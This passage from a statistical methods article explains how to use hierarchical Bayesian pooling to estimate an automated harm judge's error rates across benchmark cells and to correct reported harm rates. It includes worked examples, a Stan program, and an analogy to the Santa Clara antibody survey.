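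The harm rates also need a carefully chosen prior. Gelman and Carpenter gave their county's infection rate a uniform prior, which has little effect when one site has thousands of tests but much more in small cells. If experts find 2 harmful responses among 50, a uniform prior and those labels alone give an estimate of 3/52, or 5.8%, instead of 4%. Using that prior in 40 cells would overstate the harm in all of them. Giving the harm rates their own average and spread avoids the problem, though it also shrinks them toward each other.

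Nyaga and colleagues point out that converting μ_Se back to a probability gives the sensitivity of a central cell, not the average over cells, and that analysts often confuse the two. If the central cell's sensitivity is 0.90 and σ is 1, the average over cells is about 0.87, because sensitivity can fall much further below 0.90 than it can rise above it.

### Separate effects for categories and domains

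The model so far treats all 121 cells of an eleven-by-eleven benchmark alike. But two biology cells have something in common, as do two role-play cells. For harm category i and prompt domain j, the log-odds of sensitivity can be a sum:

logit(Se for category i in domain j) = μ + category effect i + domain effect j + interaction ij

The category effects, domain effects and interactions have normal distributions centered on zero, each with its own spread. Specificity has an equation of the same form. Gelman and Carpenter model infection rates this way, with effects for age, ethnicity and postal area, and suggest adding interactions.

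As an invented example, let μ be 1.5, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.82. Suppose biology lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and a language the judge handles poorly lowers them by 0.7. Biology prompts in that language then have log-odds of 0.3 before any interaction, or a sensitivity of 0.57. An interaction of −1 would reduce the sensitivity to 0.33.

Adding category and domain effects makes better use of scarce labels. If each of the 121 cells has two labelled harmful responses, each category effect and each domain effect is estimated from 22 of them. An interaction still depends mainly on the two responses in its own cell, so the model shrinks it close to zero unless the interactions in many cells are plainly large. The model can therefore detect a judge that is poor at biology generally, or at one language generally, much more easily than one that fails only when the two occur together.

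The model can use known facts about a category or domain as predictors. It then shrinks each cell's estimated error rate toward the rate predicted from those facts instead of toward one overall average. Gelman and Carpenter warn that without a predictor such as average income, their model would shrink most of the differences between postal areas to zero. For an AI judge, useful predictors might include the length of the responses, whether the requests were harmful, and how much of the judge's training text was in the prompt's language.

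The same equation can include an effect for the model that wrote the responses. An analyst who pools labels from several models has good reason to add this effect, because the evidence that the judge's error rates differ between tested models is stronger than the evidence that they differ between harm categories.

### When sensitivity and specificity move together

Many judges score each response and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless responses follow a bell curve centred on 0, the scores of harmful responses follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.84. Lowering it to 0.5 raises sensitivity to 0.93 and cuts specificity to 0.69, while raising it to 1.5 cuts sensitivity to 0.69 and raises specificity to 0.93.

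This can happen even if the threshold stays the same. If a judge gives higher scores to everything in one domain, perhaps because the vocabulary is alarming, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold there. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore negatively correlated across such domains.

Medical statisticians allow for this by drawing both log-odds from one bivariate normal distribution. *A Unified Method for Improved Inference in Random-effects Meta-analysis* (2017) writes the distribution's covariance matrix in terms of the spreads of sensitivity and specificity and the correlation ρ between the two. The covariance is the product of all three. A rival model by Rutter and Gatsonis describes each study by its threshold and accuracy. According to *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis* (2022), statisticians later showed that the two models are identical when neither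 includes predictors.

When the model includes a correlation ρ between sensitivity and specificity, evidence about a cell's specificity also informs the estimate of its sensitivity. This could help an AI developer, since a typical cell has many harmless labelled responses and hardly any harmful ones. If ρ is strongly negative and a cell has an unusually high false-positive rate, the estimate of its sensitivity rises.

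That inference would be wrong if the judge understands some domains better than others. In the bell-curve example, with the threshold halfway between the two groups, separating them by 3 instead of 2 raises both sensitivity and specificity to 0.93, and separating them by 1 lowers both to 0.69. Differences in understanding therefore make the correlation positive. Gelman and Carpenter point out this conflict and suggest setting priors on a test's overall accuracy and on its bias, meaning how readily it trades specificity for sensitivity.

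*Bayesian bivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic test studies with interpretable priors* (2015) says that a negative correlation between false-positive and miss rates is expected in medical tests, and that building this into the prior can stabilise the analysis when there are few studies. AI developers have less reason to expect a negative correlation. When Tan and colleagues moved from harmful to harmless requests, the HarmBench judge's false-positive rate and miss rate both rose, which suggests a difference in accuracy. BeaverDam-7B's miss rate also rose, but its false-positive rate fell slightly, which looks more like a difference in threshold.

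The correlation is also hard to estimate. Nyaga and colleagues reanalyse a set of bladder cancer studies in which the standard method gave a correlation of exactly −1, and explain that estimates at this limit also exaggerate the between-study spreads. They cite Riley's earlier finding that ignoring the correlation makes little difference when sampling error is large compared with the real differences between studies. Most AI evaluations with few labels per cell have sampling error that is large compared with the real differences between cells, so it is reasonable to set ρ to zero at first or give it a prior centred on zero.

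### Cells with no labels

The model can estimate the judge's accuracy in a cell that has no expert labels. Carpenter and Gelman give the procedure for a new test site. The computer draws a plausible average and spread from the fitted model, then draws the new site's log-odds from a normal distribution with those values. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible sensitivities. The centre of the range is close to the average of the other cells, and its width reflects both how much cells differ and how uncertain the average and spread are.

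Category and domain effects can make the prediction more specific. A developer with no labels for biology prompts in Swahili can combine the biology effect estimated from other languages with the Swahili effect estimated from other categories. The interaction between biology and Swahili adds uncertainty because the model has no data on it and can only draw it at random, based on the interactions estimated for other cells.

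The judge's flags in the unlabelled cell also provide some information about its error rates there. If the judge flags 2% of responses, its false-positive rate can't be far above 2%, assuming that it flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. The flags are much less informative about sensitivity, because a low flag rate could mean that there was little harm or that the judge missed most of it.

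### Plugging in estimates versus full Bayes

The FAR.AI example treated single estimates of μ and κ as the true values. Statisticians call this plug-in method empirical Bayes. A fully Bayesian analysis instead averages over plausible values of μ and κ, weighting them by how well the data and hyperpriors support them.

The FAR.AI miss rates show how much this matters. The following figures use the log-odds scale, a normal approximation to the sampling errors, a flat prior on the average and a half-normal prior with scale 1 on the spread:

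| | Plug-in (spread fixed at 0.3) | Full Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology's miss rate | 29% (21–37%) | 29% (20–40%) |
| Miss rate in a new, unlabelled domain | 23% (15–36%) | 23% (8–50%) |

The unknown spread has less effect on the estimate for biology, which has 60 harmful responses, than on the estimate for a new domain, which has none. The data support spreads from nearly 0 to about 1.2, but a plug-in analysis leaves out the upper part of that range. Its interval suggests that the judge would catch at least 64% of harmful responses in a new domain, while the interval from the full analysis extends down to 50%.

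Plug-in estimates have another weakness when there are few cells. If the observed rates vary no more than they would by chance, the estimated spread is zero and the method pools the cells completely. With five domains like FAR.AI's and a true spread of 5.6 points, this would happen about 30% of the time. Every domain would then get the same miss rate, with an interval that allows for no real differences between them.

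Gelman and Carpenter argue that an analyst with few calibration studies must constrain the spread somehow, with or without Bayesian methods. Assuming that the spread is zero is a stronger assumption than giving it a prior. Their reanalysis of the Santa Clara antibody survey shows how much the choice of prior can change a corrected rate. With many cells, the data give a better estimate of the spread, and the plug-in and full Bayesian results become closer.

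### Fitting the model in Stan

Stan is a programming language in which the analyst writes down the model's distributions and the software draws samples from the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns after seeing the data. This program adapts Gelman and Carpenter's published code to cells, with one sensitivity, specificity and harm rate for each:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=1> C;             // number of cells
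  array[C] int<lower=0> m;    // responses with expert labels
  array[C] int<lower=0> m1;   // labelled harmful
  array[C] int<lower=0> m0;   // labelled harmless
  array[C] int<lower=0> x;    // labelled harmful and flagged
  array[C] int<lower=0> z;    // labelled harmless and unflagged
  array[C] int<lower=0> N;    // responses without expert labels
  array[C] int<lower=0> F;    // of these, flagged
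}
parameters {
  real mu_se;
  real mu_sp;
  real mu_h;
  real<lower=0> sigma_se;
  real<lower=0> sigma_sp;
  real<lower=0> sigma_h;
  vector<offset=mu_se, multiplier=sigma_se>[C] logit_se;
  vector<offset=mu_sp, multiplier=sigma_sp>[C] logit_sp;
  vector<offset=mu_h, multiplier=sigma_h>[C] logit_h;
}
transformed parameters {
  vector[C] se = inv_logit(logit_se);
  vector[C] sp = inv_logit(logit_sp);
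  vector[C] h = inv_logit(logit_h);
}
model {
  mu_se ~ logistic(0, 1);
  mu_sp ~ logistic(0, 1);
  mu_h ~ logistic(0, 1);
  sigma_se ~ normal(0, 1);
  sigma_sp ~ normal(0, 1);
  sigma_h ~ normal(0, 1);
  logit_se ~ normal(mu_se, sigma_se);
  logit_sp ~ normal(mu_sp, sigma_sp);
  logit_h ~ normal(mu_h, sigma_h);
  m1 ~ binomial(m, h);
  x ~ binomial(m1, se);
  z ~ binomial(m0, sp);
  F ~ binomial(N, h .* se + (1 - h) .* (1 - sp));
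}
```

Each sample contains a full set of sensitivities, specificities and harm rates, drawn jointly. The middle 95% of a cell's sampled harm rates is therefore an interval for its corrected harm rate that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The sampled harm rates can't be negative, unlike Rogan–Gladen estimates.

The "offset" and "multiplier" settings solve a common problem with hierarchical models. When the spread is near zero, all the cells' values must lie very close to the average, and the sampler has difficulty moving through that narrow region. With these settings, Stan samples each cell's distance from the average in units of the spread. That distance has a similar scale whether the spread is large or small.

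Carpenter and Gelman ran four chains of 4,000 iterations each and discarded the first half of every chain. They also set the sampler to take smaller steps. Stan reports a statistic called R-hat, which should be very close to 1 if the chains agree. A developer who copies their notebook should check the scale of the hyperpriors on the spreads. The published run sets it to 0.01, which forces the spreads almost to zero, so the program does almost complete pooling.

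### Exchangeability, and analysts who decline to pool

Shrinking every cell toward the same average assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, an analyst has no reason to expect the judge to be more accurate in one cell than in another. Accuracy can still vary widely between cells, because the model can estimate a large spread. The assumption fails if the analyst expects the judge to do worse in Swahili than in English. Adding language as a predictor weakens the assumption, which then has to hold only among cells with the same predictor values.

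Gelman and Carpenter say that one of the two biggest assumptions in their analysis is that past accuracy studies are relevant to the current one. If the current study might have unusual measurement properties, they write, the model needs more information or further assumptions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that an AI judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another, because the errors can depend on the record of actions that the judge reads. Predicting the error rates in an unlabelled cell is therefore riskier for a new agent than for one that experts have already labelled in other cells.

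Some analysts decide their units are too different to pool. In *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates*, Pugh, Levin and colleagues (2023) used antibody surveys from 26 locations that relied on 13 different tests. They pooled other information across locations but estimated each test's sensitivity and specificity separately, because the tests detect different antibodies and bind to different parts of the virus. They assumed each test was equally accurate in every location that used it. An AI judge used in many cells is more like one test used in many locations than like 13 different tests, but the assumption of equal accuracy in every cell is hard to defend given the evidence that judges vary between prompts.

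Pugh and colleagues could also keep the tests separate because their smallest validation sample of positive cases was 29, far more than the two harmful responses in a typical cell of the 40-cell example. They still used informative priors, because small samples give imprecise estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared automated judges of answers to factual questions. They call their model hierarchical, but it gives each judge's sensitivity and specificity its own flat prior. Each prior carries only as much weight as two labels, and the priors share no information between judges. The judges ranged from exact text matching to language models, so there was little reason to expect one judge's error rates to predict another's. The analysis also allows for mistakes by the human annotators. If one person marks an answer correct,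 its probability of being correct averages 0.75 under the prior, rising to 0.83 if a second person agrees.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a version that groups responses by the judge's confidence. It estimates each group's error rates separately, within limits set in advance to prevent extreme estimates. These limits partly replace the information that a hierarchical model takes from other cells, but an analyst has to justify them for every group.

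Two other 2026 papers pool information about AI judges, though not about sensitivity and specificity. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the model most similar to the one described here. It corrects continuous scores with a straight line for each scoring rubric, and draws the lines' intercepts and slopes from shared normal distributions. Five human-scored examples are too few to determine a rubric's slope, so the estimate comes mostly from the other rubrics. When a rubric's slope is probably below about 0.3, the paper recommends that developers investigate the judge's prompt instead of continuing to correct its scores.

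*AGORA* (2026) combines several judges' scores and estimates how well each judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones. It shrinks the influence of uninformative judges toward zero and leaves that of informative judges largely unchanged. The paper's stated reason is that a pool of judges often mixes useful ones with nearly useless ones, so a prior that pulled them all toward one typical value would fit badly.

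## How strongly does pooling drive the corrected harm rate in a cell with few labels?

Pooling changes a cell's estimated sensitivity and specificity, which are used to correct the harm rate that developers report. In a cell with few expert labels, the same data can give a corrected harm rate of 5% or 17%, depending on how strongly the model pools. The size of the effect depends on which error rate the pooling changes. It is also hard to determine because there are few labels for deciding how strongly to pool.

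### How the corrected rate responds to each error rate

Two slopes describe how the Rogan–Gladen estimate h reacts to a small change in either error rate. Lee and colleagues derive both on the way to their variance formula, where they appear squared:

change in h per unit of sensitivity = −h / J

change in h per unit of specificity = (1 − h) / J

Sensitivity applies only to harmful responses and specificity only to harmless ones, so an error in either shifts the corrected rate in proportion to the share of responses it applies to. At a harm rate of 2%, an error in specificity therefore shifts the corrected rate 49 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. If J is 0.83, raising the assumed specificity by one point raises the corrected rate by 1.2 points, more than half of the rate itself. Raising the assumed sensitivity by one point lowers it by 0.02 points. The ratio falls to 9 at a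 harm rate of 10% and to 1 at 50%.

A random sample of labels partly compensates for this, because at a 2% harm rate it contains 49 harmless responses for every harmful one. But with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, uncertainty about specificity still contributes about 7.5 times as much to the variance of the corrected rate as uncertainty about sensitivity does.

The slopes hold only for small errors, and pooling can move a sparse cell's sensitivity by 60 points. Fiedler works out the error for changes of any size, assuming large samples. Suppose a cell's true harm rate is h and the judge's true error rates there are Se and Sp, but the analyst uses Se′ and Sp′ from elsewhere, with J′ = Se′ + Sp′ − 1. Then

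error in the corrected rate = [h(Se − Se′) − (1 − h)(Sp − Sp′)] / J′

Fiedler applies this to mathematics questions, where one judge's sensitivity and specificity were both about 6 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma's true accuracy was 73.8%, and the formula predicts that using Qwen's error rates would understate it by 5.4 points. The actual error was 7.3 points, and Fiedler attributes the remainder to sampling noise. The same mismatch would distort a low harm rate more. It would add about 11 points to a true rate of 2%, giving a corrected rate of about 13%.

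### One harmful response caught out of four

Suppose a judge flags 6% of the responses in a cell and has a known specificity of 0.98. Experts have found four harmful responses there, and the judge caught one of them. Its average sensitivity across all cells is 0.85. The shrinkage formula gives these results for different strengths of pooling:

| Pooling | Between-cell spread that κ implies | Estimated sensitivity | Corrected harm rate |
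|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 17.4% |
| κ = 2 | 21 points | 0.45 | 9.3% |
| κ = 20 | 8 points | 0.75 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 0 points | 0.85 | 4.8% |

The corrected rate in each row is the same 4 points of excess flags divided by a different J. Most of the fall in this rate comes from weak pooling, because adding two imaginary responses at the average sensitivity nearly halves it. The same rise in sensitivity changes the corrected rate much more when J is small than when it is large. An analyst who used the slope at complete pooling to estimate the corrected rate at a sensitivity of 0.25 would therefore get 8.3%, less than half the correct 17.4%.

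The arithmetic is the same whether the judge really is that poor in this cell or was unlucky with four responses. The result depends on κ, which the data may barely constrain. The rough interval for the spread of FAR.AI's miss rates ran from zero to more than 20 points, which covers nearly everything between complete pooling and κ = 2.

Adding cells is only limited help in estimating how much the judge's sensitivity varies across cells if each has only a couple of harmful labels. With 40 cells and two labelled harmful responses in each, the only evidence about this spread is how often the judge's two verdicts in a cell agree. If average sensitivity is 0.85, they should agree in about 30 cells when κ is 20 and in about 33 when κ is 2, but that count varies by two or three cells by chance alone.

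The labels can also be used to estimate the harm rate without the judge. If the four harmful responses came from a random sample of 50, the estimate is 8%, with an exact 95% interval from 2% to 19%. Every corrected harm rate in the table lies inside that interval, so we can't tell from these labels which strength of pooling is right.

### Two false alarms in fifty

Pooling specificity can change the harm rate just as much, even when the specificity itself changes far less. In another invented cell, the judge flags 5% of responses and has a known sensitivity of 0.85. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 50 harmless responses that experts labelled, and its average specificity across cells is 0.99.

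| Pooling | Estimated specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.2% |
| κ = 200 | 0.984 | 4.1% |
| Complete | 0.99 | 4.8% |

A change of three points in specificity quadruples the harm rate. Pooling raises the estimate here but lowered it in the previous cell, so a developer can't assume that pooled harm rates are always cautious or always lenient. A κ of 200 corresponds to a between-cell spread of 0.7 points, which is plausible for a judge whose specificity averages 0.99, even though 200 may sound like heavy pooling.

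Without pooling, a single label can noticeably change the corrected harm rate. It would be 3.6% with one false alarm instead of two, and −1.3% with three.

### Why the plug-in rates need intervals

Each rate in the two tables is a plug-in value, calculated by inserting one estimated error rate into the correction. A Bayesian analysis instead draws many plausible error rates, corrects with each and summarises the results. The mean of those corrected rates generally differs from the rate calculated at the mean sensitivity because the correction is nonlinear. A 0.2 drop in J raises the harm rate by more than a 0.2 increase would reduce it.

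In the cell where the judge caught one of four harmful responses, we hold the flag rate and specificity fixed and draw the sensitivity from its beta distribution. With κ = 2, the mean harm rate is 12.3%, against a plug-in value of 9.3%, and the 95% interval is 5% to 39%. With κ = 20, the mean is 5.6%, almost the same as the plug-in value, and the interval is 4.6% to 7.4%. Stronger pooling therefore makes the estimate look much more precise, even though the cell still has only four harmful labels. Without pooling, the exact interval for the sensitivity is 0.006 to 0.81, which is consistent with any harm rate from 5% to 100%.

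For specificity, by contrast, the posterior mean and the plug-in value are both 4.1% in the cell with two false alarms and κ = 200. But the interval runs from 1.9% to 5.4%, so reporting only the plug-in value would hide an almost threefold range.

Lee and colleagues' approximation for the bias of the plug-in estimate has the same pattern. Sampling noise in sensitivity pushes the estimate up, and noise in specificity pushes it down. The approximation assumes reasonably large samples, so it cannot replace an interval in a cell with four harmful responses.

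### Fifty positives in Santa Clara County

The clearest worked example of a pooled correction at a low rate comes from medicine. In April 2020, a research team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for COVID-19 antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population, the team reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That implied a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

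The result depended on the test's specificity. The team's first report used 401 samples known to be negative, two of which tested positive. That false-positive rate, 0.5%, would account for a third of the positive tests in the survey, and 1.5% would account for all of them. Gelman and Carpenter used those data without the population weights and obtained a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate.

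Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, compared the full posterior with the delta method, the normal approximation that the research team had used. With population weights included in both calculations, the delta method gave an interval of 1.7% to 3.9%. The full posterior with uniform priors gave 0.1% to 3.5% and had a second peak at zero, which an approximation built around the best estimate can't represent. The variance formula for AI judges comes from the delta method, so it has the same weakness when a cell's flag rate is close to the judge's false-positive rate.

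The team's second report added evidence on the test's accuracy from 13 studies of specificity, with 3,324 known negative samples, and three studies of sensitivity, with 157 known positive samples. The test detected 78 of 85 positive samples in one sensitivity study, 27 of 37 in another and 25 of 35 in the third. The survey itself included no samples of known status, so it corresponds to a cell without expert labels.

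Gelman and Carpenter say that these data contradict complete pooling, so they fit a hierarchical model instead. An earlier blog post by Gelman (2020), *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, fits similar models. The table shows how the results depend on the scale of the half-normal hyperprior on each between-study spread:

| Analysis | Scale for sensitivity spread | Scale for specificity spread | Infection rate, 95% interval | Sensitivity in the survey, 95% interval |
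|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman, complete pooling | – | – | 0.7–1.9% | 0.76–0.88 |
| Gelman and Carpenter, weak hyperprior | 1 | 1 | 0–16.0% | 0.07–1.00 |
| Gelman and Carpenter, stronger hyperprior | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1–2.1% | 0.62–0.96 |
| Gelman, stronger for sensitivity only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3–2.4% | 0.63–0.91 |

Under the weak hyperprior, the upper limit for the infection rate is 16%, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive. A rate that high would require the test to miss at least nine infections in ten. The hyperprior allows this because three studies can't rule out a very large spread in sensitivity, and with a large spread the survey's own sensitivity could be almost anything. Gelman's last analysis tightens only the hyperprior for sensitivity, which lowers the upper limit to 2.4%.

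Gelman and Carpenter's median infection rate is 1.6% under both hyperpriors. The mean is less stable. In Gelman's version with the weak hyperprior, it is 3.0%, well above the median of 1.7%, because a few draws have very high infection rates. A developer who reported only the median would miss this instability.

Gelman and Carpenter then varied the scales of the two hyperpriors. The updated code in *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) fits the model 55 times, with five scales for the sensitivity spread and eleven for the specificity spread, all between 0.01 and 1. When the scale for sensitivity is large, the data barely constrain the upper limit of the infection rate, and Gelman and Carpenter conclude that this scale must be 0.5 or less. The scale for specificity can be large because 13 studies provide enough information about that spread, but a scale close to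 zero makes the lower limit too high.

### What the survey implies for a judge with few cells

The 157 positive samples would have been enough to estimate a single sensitivity well, but they came from only three studies, which was too few to show how much sensitivity varies. Similarly, adding expert labels to the same five harm categories improves the estimate of an AI judge's error rates in each category, but five categories still give little information about how much those rates vary and what to expect in a sixth.

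Gelman and Carpenter addressed this with outside knowledge. They did not believe that these tests could have a sensitivity below 50%, so they chose a hyperprior that made such low values unlikely. With a spread of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, about two thirds of new studies would have a sensitivity between 0.78 and 0.87.

Developers of AI judges can't adopt that assumption as easily. The GPT judge in *MultiBreak*'s audit had a sensitivity of only 4% on one model's responses. Even if its true sensitivity was higher, a hyperprior that excludes very low sensitivities is hard to defend without labels. If the corrected rate in a cell with few labels changes materially when the scale increases from 0.3 to 1, the developer should report both results and the reason for preferring one.

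### What the unlabelled flags add

In a joint model, a cell's flag rate also limits its false-positive rate. In the cell with two false alarms among 50 harmless responses, the labels alone allow a false-positive rate of up to 13.7%. The cell's 5% flag rate rules out most of that range without more labelling.

The Santa Clara survey shows how strong this effect can be. Under the weak hyperprior, Gelman and Carpenter's central estimates for the average and spread imply that about one new site in 40 would have a specificity below 0.91. The survey had no samples known to be negative, yet the interval for its own specificity is 0.987 to 1, because only 1.5% of its tests were positive. By comparison, one of the 13 studies tested 31 known negative samples, and Gelman's interval for its specificity is 0.88 to 0.996.

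Flags constrain sensitivity much less than specificity. If a judge flags 6% of responses, its sensitivity must be at least 6%, since even a cell full of harmful responses would otherwise produce fewer flags. In their notebook, Gelman and Vehtari measure the difference by slightly changing the weight of the survey's 50 positive tests and recording how far each estimate moves. The score is 0.022 for the survey's specificity and 0.001 for its sensitivity. The estimated infection rate moves about ten times as much when they reweight the hyperpriors on the two averages (0.102) as when they reweight the survey result (0.010), and the software marks this estimate as possibly dominated by the prior.

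Feedback from the flags can also mislead. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and flags 12% of responses in a cell with no expert labels. A harm rate of 12% with a false-positive rate of 2% would produce about the same flag rate as a harm rate of 4% with a false-positive rate of 9%. If the model estimates that harm rates vary little between cells and specificity varies a lot, it will favor the explanation with more false positives, and could mistake unusually high harm in a cell for poor specificity.

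### When the model pools harm rates too

The model described earlier also gives the cells' harm rates their own average and spread, so other cells affect the result that way too. In the cell with one harmful response caught out of four, a flag rate of 6% only narrows the harm rate and sensitivity to a curve of possible pairs, such as a harm rate of 17.4% with a sensitivity of 0.25, or 5.5% with 0.75. Pooling either one selects part of the curve and so determines the other.

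The table compares four versions of the model for that cell, with the flag rate and specificity treated as known. The pooled harm rates have a typical value of 4% and a spread of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, so about two thirds of cells lie between 2.5% and 6.4%. Each entry is the median with a 95% interval. The calculation ignores any information from the share of labeled responses that are harmful.

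| | Flat prior on the harm rate | Pooled harm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior on sensitivity | 23% (7–90%) | 7.3% (4.8–13%) |
| Sensitivity pooled with κ = 20 | 5.5% (4.6–7.6%) | 5.3% (4.5–7.1%) |

Pooling the harm rates lowers the median from 23% to 7.3%, even though the model doesn't pool the judge's sensitivity. A developer who turns off pooling for sensitivity to expose a cell where the judge is weak may therefore still get a reassuring harm rate, because the harm rates are pooled. Flat priors also affect the estimate, because they treat a harm rate between 50% and 60% as just as likely as one below 10%. This is why the 23% median is even higher than the unpooled estimate of 17.4%.

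Once the model pools sensitivity strongly, pooling the harm rates as well makes little difference.

### Correcting first and pooling afterwards

A simpler procedure corrects each cell separately and then fits a hierarchical model to the corrected rates. Payami, Aghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence and epidemiological dynamics of bovine ephemeral fever*, did this with studies of a cattle virus, adjusting the infection rates for test errors before pooling them. The adjusted prevalence of active infection was 24%, but the hierarchical model's average was 56%. They attribute the gap to studies that sampled during outbreaks, so it doesn't measure any error introduced by correcting first.

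An invented cell shows this drawback. Suppose harm rates average 6% across cells, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a judge with a specificity of 0.98 flags 12% of one cell's responses. The judge again caught one of four harmful responses. Correcting the flag rate before pooling gives a harm rate of 43%, with a standard error of about 41 points. The hierarchical model then gives this estimate only 1% of the weight and returns 6.4%, so the judge's high flag rate has almost no effect on the result.

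Pooling the sensitivity before correcting, with κ = 20 and an average of 0.85, gives 13.7% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Pulling that estimate toward the average harm rate gives 12.6%. A joint fit, which does both steps at once, would give a similar figure unless it attributed the extra flags to poor specificity. Correcting before pooling loses the information in the flag rate, which may rest on thousands of responses, because the noise from four labels outweighs it.

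The two-step procedure also forces the analyst to discard or alter negative corrected rates before pooling, because they have no log-odds. And if the judge happens to catch both of two harmful responses in a cell, that cell gets a low corrected rate and, under the usual formula, no sampling error for sensitivity, so the second step gives it too much weight.

Surveys that need rates for many subgroups can avoid this by fitting everything together. *High seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Burkina-Faso, Ghana and Madagascar in 2021* combines a hierarchical model of the test's sensitivity and specificity with a regression for infection. It then adjusts the results to each region's population by age, sex and administrative area.

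### The overall harm rate

Developers usually want an overall harm rate as well as one for each cell. If w is a cell's share of the responses in the benchmark, or in expected use, and h is its harm rate, the overall rate is the sum of w × h over all cells. The analyst should calculate this sum within each posterior draw, using that draw's harm rates for all cells, and then take the mean and interval of the sums across draws.

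Combining the cells' separate intervals as if they were independent gives an overall interval that is too narrow, because the cells share the same uncertain average error rates. Suppose there are 40 equal cells, each with a harm rate of 4%, a J of 0.83 and an independent standard error of 1 point, and the judge's average specificity has a standard error of half a point. A half-point error in average specificity moves every cell's corrected rate by about 0.58 points in the same direction. Averaging over the 40 cells reduces the independent part to 0.16 points but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.60 points, whereas treating the cells as independent gives 0.18.

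Gelman and Vehtari's code calculates an overall infection rate in this way across 1,856 combinations of sex, ethnicity, age and postal area. The survey's individual records are not public, so the code assigns the 50 positive tests to people at random. The 90% interval for the overall rate is about 0% to 2%. The notebook also prints intervals for three individual cells, which run from 0% to 2% or 3%. Averaging the cells hardly narrowed the interval, because every cell relied on the same test, whose error rates were uncertain.

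Joint draws also matter for comparing cells, because separate intervals don't show how precisely the difference between two cells is estimated. An error in the shared average specificity shifts the estimates for two cells with similar harm rates by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them can be less uncertain than either rate.

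## When does pooling hide a domain in which the judge performs badly?

Partial pooling makes estimates of a judge's accuracy better on average by moving them all toward the middle. The estimate for a domain where the judge really does perform badly moves too, so it ends up too favourable. The size of this error depends on how far the judge's accuracy in that domain is from its accuracy in the others, how many expert labels the domain has and how strongly the model pools.

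### The error in a single cell

Suppose the judge has a true sensitivity of s in one cell and an average sensitivity of μ over all cells. The pooled estimate gives a weight of w = n/(n + κ) to the judge's record on the cell's n harmful labelled responses, and the remaining weight to μ. If μ and κ are fixed, the estimate has

bias = (1 − w)(μ − s)

variance = w² · s(1 − s)/n

Without pooling, w is 1, so the bias is zero and the variance is s(1 − s)/n. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the mean squared error, the usual measure of how far an estimate tends to be from the truth. Pooling increases it when

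(1 − w)²(μ − s)² > (1 − w²) · s(1 − s)/n

Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² and replacing w with n/(n + κ) turns this into

(μ − s)² > s(1 − s) · (1/n + 2/κ)

Pooling hurts a cell with few labels only if the cell is far from the average, because its own rate is so noisy that pulling it toward even a badly chosen target makes it more accurate. As labels accumulate, the 1/n term vanishes and the distance beyond which pooling hurts approaches roughly 1.4 times the between-cell spread. This distance is somewhat larger for cells below the average, where s(1 − s) is larger.

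The table compares a typical cell with one where the judge catches only 40% of harmful responses. It uses an average sensitivity of 0.85 and a κ of 20, which corresponds to a between-cell spread of 8 percentage points. Errors are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Harmful labels in the cell | Weight on own labels | Typical cell: error without pooling → with | Weak cell: error without pooling → with | Pooling hurts if sensitivity is below |
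|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 25 → 2 | 35 → 41 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 17% | 18 → 3 | 24 → 38 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 50% | 8 → 4 | 11 → 23 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 71% | 5 → 4 | 7 → 14 | 0.69 |

The weak cell's pooled estimate improves only slowly as labels are added. With 50 items labeled harmful, which would require experts to label about 1,250 items at a 4% harm rate, it is still twice as far off as the unpooled estimate. Pooling also makes estimates less accurate for cells where the judge is nearly perfect (above 0.96 with four labels), but there it makes the judge look worse than it is.

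The average error across cells does not show this problem. Suppose the weak cell is one of forty, and the other 39 have the average and spread that the model assumes. With four harmful labels in each cell, pooling cuts the average error from about 18 points to 9. A developer who chose a method by average error would therefore choose pooling, even though it makes the estimate for the weak cell worse.

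Mean squared error also treats noise and bias as equally bad, although noise is much easier to notice. Without pooling, the estimate for the weak cell varies widely from sample to sample, and its wide interval shows this. With pooling and four harmful labels, the estimate averages about 0.78 and hardly varies. Even if the judge missed all four, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.52 to 0.87, so no result could give an interval that contains the true value of 0.40.

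Hoff and Tokdar (2025) note in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* that shrinkage estimates generally have an average bias near zero across groups but may be biased for a particular group. Similarly, 95% intervals can contain the truth about 95% of the time on average across groups, but far less often for a group that lies far from the others. In their example of a study that looks for underperforming schools, a county superintendent might be satisfied with the average error rate across schools, while the staff of a school identified as underperforming would care about the error rate for their own school.

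The damage comes from the assumed distribution of sensitivities. With a κ of 20, only about one cell in 90,000 would have a sensitivity of 0.40 or lower, so the model treats such a cell as practically impossible. If sensitivities followed that distribution, only about one cell in 550 would fall below 0.56, so few cells would have sensitivities low enough for pooling to make their estimates worse.

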